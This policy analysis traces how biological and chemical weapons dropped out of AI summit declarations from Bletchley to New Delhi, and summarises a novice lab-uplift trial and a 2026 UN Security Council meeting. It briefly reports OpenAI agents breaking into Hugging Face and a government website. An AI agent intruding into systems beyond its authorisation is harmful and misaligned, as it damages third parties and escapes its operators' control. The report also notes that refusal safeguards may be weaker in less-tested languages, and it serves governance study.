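When the 2026 edition appeared, the results of a study of novices, part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, were still pending. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial with the same funder, came out about two weeks later. It describes the trial as the largest and longest experiment of its kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

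The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory.

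Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had five tasks, starting with using a pipette accurately. Three formed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together these tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

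| Result | With AI | Internet only | How often chance alone would favour AI at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 76% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The result in the third row passes the usual test for statistical significance, but the researchers made several comparisons, so one may look significant by chance.

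There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

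The trial was too small to be conclusive. Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but the work proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The finding of no significant difference means that a very large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

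### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

The participants could use o3, which had outscored most of the virologists. The two results are compatible because the virology test measured a model's answers to questions written by experts, while the trial measured what beginners managed to do. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this difference to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car.

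An expert can describe a problem precisely and follow up on a vague answer, but a novice asking for help may not know which details matter. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, which suggests that more prompting was not enough.

The novice then has to recognise mistakes. For the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. AISI had found a similar weakness when it asked models to design such DNA constructs by themselves. The models could retrieve the pieces but struggled to put them together correctly.

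Physical skill also mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video, unlike text, can show how to handle a sample. Participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also weakens one of the reassuring arguments, because some tacit knowledge seems easier to acquire from the internet than biosecurity specialists had assumed, at least in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Active Site had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Five of them completed the entire core sequence.

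A real attacker would have to obtain that equipment and the materials, a step the trial left out. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. However, an attacker might have more training, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

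### Evidence on newer models

All of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, which participants had for only the last 15 days, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they had for only the last four. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Work published since then mostly concerns models' knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that Beam was among the best performers on the virology test, using only the questions that need no images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. It also states that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether a model could help someone through an entire biological attack. OpenAI's biological evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-6 a few weeks earlier also scored the model rather than people working with it.

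Experts have nevertheless become more worried. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists, warned that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). That report, from November, still cites the February edition of the Safety Report.

Newer models probably help novices more than those of mid-2025 did, since they make fewer mistakes and people have more practice using them. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems with far lower error rates in analysing sequences, which would address the weakness that hurt participants on the DNA task. Better models help less with poor manual technique or missing equipment, so test scores may keep rising much faster than success in the laboratory, and only another trial could show how large the gap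 is now.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official announcement, refers to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 "countries and international organisations". The edition names 29 countries, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
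- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico

The United States is not on the list, although a US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the interim edition. American experts still helped write the new edition, and American companies reviewed it, including OpenAI, which was not among the reviewers of the January 2025 edition.

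Backing the report meant less than signing a summit declaration, because the panel still only advised the writers, and a government did not endorse the judgement on weapons by taking part. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The British and Indian governments also supplied forewords, neither of which mentioned biological or chemical weapons. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote that AI safety for his country and the Global South was closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

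## New Delhi, February 2026, and the months since

Governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact on 19 February 2026, 16 days after the new Safety Report came out. The declaration doesn't mention the report, biological or chemical weapons, or any other misuse of AI. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement.

### The text and its signatories

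India built the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), available from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has a short passage on each. The closest to Bletchley's concerns is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They add that it remains important to better understand "the potential security aspects". The passage reads most naturally as a concern for protecting AI systems from attack, and only a generous reading would extend it to terrorists using chatbots.

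The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "misuse", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Even the Paris statement referred to risks once.

In the passage on science, the participants wanted to remove "structural barriers" to AI research infrastructure, and took note of a new network of institutions that use AI for science. The passage did not include a caution about biological design tools, though it was a natural place for one because these tools often come from academic laboratories. The participants also wrote that open-source applications could help AI to spread "where appropriate", without specifying when that would be.

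The embassy's list of signatories has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Two more countries probably joined later, since Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU a few days afterwards, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, which they had not done together at a summit since Bletchley. Russia and Iran also endorsed it.

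The reasons Washington could accept the text are fairly clear. Vance had attacked excessive regulation in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration proposes none. American officials had also reportedly disliked the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", and neither appears in the declaration.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. Downing Street had rejected the Paris statement as too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention national security at all, and on governance it offers a set of voluntary platforms. By the standard Britain applied in Paris, it should have refused again. Ministers may have thought a second refusal would offend the host for little gain, but that is a guess.

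Governments also had time to ask for a sentence on weapons or severe risks, but none is known to have done so. Officials in Brussels sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, nine days before the final declaration.

### The companies' new promises

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on the same day. The name resembles that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul, with "Impact" in place of "Safety". According to PTI's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, leading AI companies and Indian developers promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, which would inform policy on jobs and other subjects, and to strengthen tests of how models perform in different languages and settings.

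Neither promise, as the press reported them, concerns weapons, thresholds or a decision to withhold a model. Multilingual testing could still help a little, because a model that refuses a dangerous question in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less. A company that checks its safeguards in Hindi or Swahili might find the gap. But the companies promised only to look at how well their models work, so they would have to choose to test the safeguards too.

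The governments and companies at New Delhi neither renewed nor reviewed the Seoul commitments. The Paris signatories had "noted" the earlier commitments, whereas the New Delhi declaration refers only in general terms to voluntary measures by industry. Several of the companies that signed at Seoul still had no safety framework, and Anthropic rewrote its own five days after the declaration.

### India's case and the case against

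Vaishnaw described India's approach to AI as one of democratisation, scale and sovereignty, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). When he announced the company commitments, he said they put India at the forefront of building "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance". The declaration's signatories similarly wrote that AI fulfils its promise only if humanity shares the benefits, and that countries need affordable access to computing and other resources.

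These priorities are reasonable for a government whose citizens speak many languages and mostly use models built elsewhere. For them, the most likely failure is an AI system that is too expensive or works badly in their language. The French organisers had made a similar argument in Paris. Perrigo (2026), reporting for TIME, called the Delhi summit the largest AI summit ever held, with hundreds of thousands of people attending over six days.

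The summit had moved far from Britain's original purpose for the series. RUSI complained that Paris had given up Bletchley's useful focus on extreme risks. That complaint applies more strongly to New Delhi, where the participants dropped the subject from the text entirely and did not suggest another forum for it.

A sentence on biological misuse would have been consistent with India's priorities and taken nothing away from the seven pillars. A pathogen released in one country can spread to others and would do the most damage where hospitals are weakest, so governments in the Global South have at least as much reason as Britain to want safeguards against such misuse.

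The British agenda at Bletchley gave misuse equal billing with existential risk, but people remember the summit as having been about existential risk. In a collection of essays from April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described the series as having begun with "the existential risks of frontier AI systems". A later host that remembers only the argument about human extinction can dismiss all of Bletchley as speculation, including its concerns about weapons.

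### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced this in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Swiss plans published so far are general. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and "the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, a UN telecommunications agency's annual meeting on practical uses of AI. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, and the Swiss delegate in charge is Fabiola Gianotti, a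 physicist who ran the CERN laboratory for almost ten years.

None of these press accounts mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. The word "safe" has returned, though, and more than six months remain before the summit. Gianotti could put weapons on the agenda under the second priority as it is worded now.

### Amodei's proposal to the Security Council

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 at a meeting convened by France. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a specialist publication that called it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

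The table relies on press accounts, except for the British entry, which comes from the published speech.

| Speaker | Main concerns | Biological or chemical weapons | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | Not reported | A common definition of AI incidents; shared reporting |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that people no longer understand or control | Not reported | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
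| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, loss of control | Biological weapons named | A ban on using AI to make them; standards for testing models |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Not reported | Disclosure of incidents; open models |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Global control of AI | Not reported | Sharing best practice between governments |
| Fu Cong, China | Technological monopoly, misinformation | Not reported | Cross-border cooperation; regulation of companies |
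| Ed Miliband, United Kingdom | Misuse, unsafe models | "Biosecurity", once | Testing, transparency and stronger defences |

Cyber-attacks and uncontrolled AI agents were prominent because recent incidents had involved both. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Delangue described the attack to the Council. The same day, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had also got into a government website, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Nobody at the meeting is reported to have described a comparable case involving a pathogen.

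Amodei offered his proposed ban as an example of a "narrow" agreement that every country could support, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He was probably right that few governments would object, partly because the ban would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover weapons made with a chatbot's help.

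Amodei's other proposals come closer to addressing what those instruments leave out, the duty of the company behind the chatbot. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess the most capable models. He also wanted common standards for testing them. These proposals would be much harder to agree on. The Security Council could in principle require all governments to impose duties on AI developers, much as it required them in 2004 to control weapons materials, but Amodei is not reported to have asked for this.

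The United States would probably veto it anyway. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A ban aimed only at users might survive that objection and could give governments a reason to discuss the harder question later. Unlike Amodei, Delangue warned the Council against "fear-based narratives". Both men have commercial interests at stake, since Delangue's company depends on open models and Amodei's sells a closed one.

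### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had already tried to discuss AI risk in Geneva in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed. Officials told the newspaper that they had returned to the idea of talks in May 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

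People outside government also wanted weapons on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, urged the United States and China to look for common ground on keeping AI from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. They cited an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Experts from the two countries have also met unofficially since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with an American participant, lists biological and cyber risks among their shared concerns.

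Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The ministers at Seoul had also used the term "non-state actors" in their sentence on chemical and biological weapons. Bessent did not say what he feared such actors would do. He may have meant hacking, since he was speaking a few weeks after the alarm over Mythos.

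The September announcement was no more specific about weapons. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of keeping the technology under human control. None of these accounts of the announcement mentions biological or chemical misuse.

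On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel for incidents also suits cyber-attacks better than biological or chemical weapons. A runaway agent leaves traces on other people's computers within hours, but a government that discovers a model can help with a pathogen may not regard that capability as an incident.

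### What British ministers have said since

In September 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, still explicitly named novel chemical and biological weapons among the dangers of AI. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he told the Security Council that every "diplomat, peacebuilder, terrorist" now carried superhuman expertise in a smartphone.

His colleagues were less specific in 2026. In July Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) lists autonomous weapons, chatbots that radicalise people, and abuse imagery as examples. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. He expected companies to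 give Britain full visibility of their new models, but the danger he described at length was Russian disinformation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

Miliband, Cooper's successor, spoke to the Security Council the next day. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full text. He said governments had to prepare for people to misuse AI even if they tested every model, and gave cyber defences, critical infrastructure and the financial system as examples of preparation. He mentioned "biosecurity" later, in a list that ran from jobs to financial stability. Miliband also spoke of a "stark warning", a phrase Sunak had used in 2023 to introduce his own government's analysis, when he put chemical and biological weapons first. Miliband was referring to what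 the companies' founders had just told the Council, and didn't mention that one of them had asked for a ban on AI-made biological weapons.

These speeches are weak evidence of what the government is doing, since the AI Security Institute still lists chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studies. They are better evidence of what ministers want other countries to discuss. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and on 19 November an MP, Victoria Collins, asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise. Her three suggestions all concerned cybersecurity or infrastructure. Chris Elmore replied for the Foreign Office on 27 November, promising action on "the most critical risks" without naming any. He said the government would give details of its priorities after the G20's Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,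 2026).

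## The cases compared: why the emphasis rose and fell

Governments agreed six main texts at the four summits. Only the statement by ministers at Seoul names chemical and biological weapons.

| Text | Agreed by | Weapons named | Actors covered | Action promised | Action delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | None | Not specified | Shared study of frontier risks; policies in each country | The Safety Report |
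| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with 10 companies | None | Not specified | Tests of new models before and after release | AISI has tested more than 30 systems |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | None | Not specified | A network of safety institutes | A first meeting and joint test in November 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological | Non-state actors | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Consultations and expert meetings; no agreed threshold |
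| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None | Nothing on severe risks | Nothing due |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | None | Voluntary platforms, none of them for severe risks | Nothing due on severe risks |

The New Delhi total includes Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which joined after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has promised to track what each summit agreed and how much of it has been carried out.

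### Stronger evidence, weaker texts

Governments wrote less about biological and chemical weapons in 2025 than in 2024, although the evidence of risk had grown, so the evidence does not explain the change in emphasis. At Seoul in 2024, ministers named chemical weapons, which the interim Safety Report had not assessed, and biological weapons, from which it had found no clear current threat. The Paris signatories mentioned neither in 2025, less than two weeks after the first full edition had found "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to both.

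The mismatch was just as clear in New Delhi. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the summit, said that real-world evidence of severe AI risks was increasing and gave biological weapons as an example. That is slightly too strong for biology, since the new Safety Report had called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". But there was still far more reason for concern than there had been at Seoul.

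Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, instead judged the danger by the harm done so far. He acknowledged that risks remained but said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Past harm is a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe, because two years without an attack were likely whether or not the risk was serious. If it were a good measure, governments could reasonably worry less with each year that passed without an attack.

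### What each host wanted

The host's priorities explain the timing much better than the British and American elections do. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" on 22 May 2024, six weeks before the British general election and more than five months before the American one. Neither result can therefore have caused France to change the name.

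Analysts disagree about what France was trying to achieve:

- Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits and sees a broader European motive. According to PodRocket's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he thought Europeans had grown tired of being seen only as regulators.
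- Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, stressed the need to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI policy, according to CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*.

DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) compares hosting a summit to hosting the Olympic Games, which is expensive but brings an economic or other return. A host seeking such a return will prefer subjects that show off its strengths. For France and India, these included local companies and wider access to AI. Britain wanted to lead on safety, so the desire for prestige gave it a reason to talk about biological and chemical weapons.

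Seoul fits this explanation less well. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to safety on the summit's agenda, which *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats as an early sign of the change in Paris. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also describes a gradual shift from safety to growth, with Seoul as an intermediate step. That may be true of the agendas, but even with a broader agenda, Seoul's one sentence on chemical and biological weapons was more specific than the earlier wording, and the next summit dropped the subject.

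British influence might explain the sentence, since Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, but Britain got only "biotechnology" into the declaration when it was the sole host. A host needs other governments' agreement to keep a subject in a declaration, though it can drop one fairly easily.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) that the early meetings had benefited from hosts with expertise in AI safety and that later hosts might have less. They proposed that the previous, current and next hosts plan together, and that a core group of leading AI countries set the agenda on advanced AI. Bengio and Yi Zeng were among the paper's 30 authors, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation. Under this plan each host would still have the final say over what its summit produced, so a future host could have left weapons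 out.

### The elections of 2024

Other analysts point to politics outside the host country. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) attributes the change in AI policy partly to new leadership in Washington and Brussels. The Brussels think tank EPC uses the heading "Then came Trump and Paris" in *The Paris Summit*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, thought the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities" and admitted that he had underestimated how fast priorities were changing.

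The best evidence of American influence on the text is a Times report, relayed by Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the report, the United States had stipulated that the Paris statement should not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. France did not accept every condition, since the published statement has "sustainable" in its title and mentions a UN scientific panel. The reported conditions did not cover biological or chemical weapons. An American objection to existential risk might have made the drafters wary of language that resembled Bletchley's, but no public evidence shows that it did.

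The British election explains even less of the change in emphasis. The new Labour government listed chemical and biological weapons first among the AI Security Institute's concerns and refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text was weak on national security.

American politics may have had more influence in New Delhi. The US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and Chatham House reports that the United States had not backed the new Safety Report. India therefore had good reason to expect that the United States would not sign a text about severe risks. This could explain why weapons stayed out of the text in 2026, but France had begun to move away from safety before Trump was elected.

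### Smaller groups and sharper texts

Chatham House blames "bloated" membership, which left safety competing for attention with every other subject. Lucia Velasco made a related argument to Transformer, asking why a leading AI power would discuss national security with countries that have almost no AI development. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about wider participation by researchers and civil society. It credits these groups with helping to bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the discussions, but says they still have little real influence.

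Larger groups didn't always produce vaguer texts than smaller ones. Weapons did disappear from the main texts between Seoul and Paris, as the number of countries more than doubled. But at Seoul itself, the leaders of ten countries and the EU left weapons out, and the next day ministers from a group almost three times as large named them. The small group at Bletchley that agreed to test models also left them out.

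The G7 provides evidence on both sides. Its 2023 code of conduct, which came out of its Hiroshima process, named all four kinds of CBRN risk, as one would expect from a small group of allies. But according to Brookings, the leaders' texts at the June 2026 summit in France did not mention the Hiroshima process, which suggests that a small group can lose interest too.

The rank of the signatories may matter more than their number, since leaders at Seoul kept to general principles while ministers filled in the details. China's participation also fits the record better than the number of signatories does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, notes that China signed at Bletchley and Paris but not at Seoul. China signed again in New Delhi, so the only one of the four broad texts that names weapons is also the only one China did not sign. However, China did not sign the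 two smaller texts either, and those do not mention weapons.

The New Delhi declaration already omitted weapons when the Council of the EU circulated a draft on 10 February. That draft is almost word for word the text that nearly 90 governments later endorsed. The declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune, but any final negotiations did not change its substance. The drafters may still have avoided weapons from the start to attract more signatures. CEPA thinks the breadth of support was "by design", because the text created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

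Those who want governments to focus on severe risks again disagree about where to discuss them. Velasco and colleagues would keep a core group inside the summits, with a second track for wider questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after Paris that trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, and preferred a separate channel for security. Chatham House favours smaller expert or regional meetings whose results governments could take to a larger summit later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still treats the summit series as a natural place to negotiate, with the thresholds promised at Seoul as a next step.

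A core group would suit biological risk in one respect, because a few countries have the companies and the classified knowledge needed for tests. But it would leave out most of the countries that an engineered disease could reach.

### Institutes, company frameworks and law

Governments could also have written less about weapons because they expected other institutions to deal with them. Those institutions' work is consistent with this explanation. The AI Security Institute still lists chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studies, and 11 of the 12 company frameworks that METR compared cover biological weapons.

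The concern has also entered regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess systemic risks, including the risk that a model helps cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law includes "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk.

These documents show that concern about weapons continued elsewhere after it disappeared from the summit texts, but not that it moved there from the summits. Before ministers met at Seoul, Britain had already founded AISI, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for weapons. For a time, therefore, the subject was receiving more attention both inside and outside the summits. No government has said that it left weapons out of the Paris or New Delhi text because an institute or a law was already dealing with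 them.

Diplomatic forums did not clearly take up the subject either. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, found that each forum limits discussion to its own remit. Negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded how people could turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military AI was outside their scope. Diplomats at the talks on autonomous weapons discussed only military systems. A commercial chatbot that helps a terrorist is a civilian product with a military consequence, so each group could regard it as outside its remit.

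Companies are an incomplete substitute for governments. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use risks were rarely a top priority and that they felt less able than the largest companies to deal with them. IAPS judged that the Seoul company commitments had limited practical effect, partly because several signatories never published a framework and others were inconsistent about transparency and outside evaluation. Attention to these risks has therefore lasted mainly where a well-resourced institute, a large company or a legislature took them up.

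### Radiological and nuclear weapons

None of the six government texts names radiological or nuclear weapons, although the EU code, the California law and many companies treat all four CBRN categories together. The governments gave no reason for the omission.

One reason experts have given for treating nuclear weapons differently is that the materials are hard to get. Bajema and Zarka summarise AI's effect on nuclear weapons in the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". This explanation fits the Seoul ministers' focus on non-state actors, though nobody has shown that it was their reason.

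### What four summits cannot separate

Too much changed between Seoul and Paris to isolate a single cause. Within nine months, the summit series had a new host and more than twice as many signatories, including China, and the US had a new administration. Some of these changes also caused others. France modelled its summit on the UN's climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, so the choice of host helped determine the number of signatories.

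*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* attributes the wider turn towards innovation to technological, commercial and political forces acting together. That is plausible, but four summits are too few to show how much each contributed. The New Delhi summit adds little to the comparison because its membership was larger still, China signed again and the same American administration was in office.

The 2027 Geneva summit could be more informative. If a large group including China and the United States names biological weapons there while Trump is still president, the host's priorities will look decisive. If the group leaves them out, the Swiss organisers' choices, American resistance and the group's size will all remain possible explanations.
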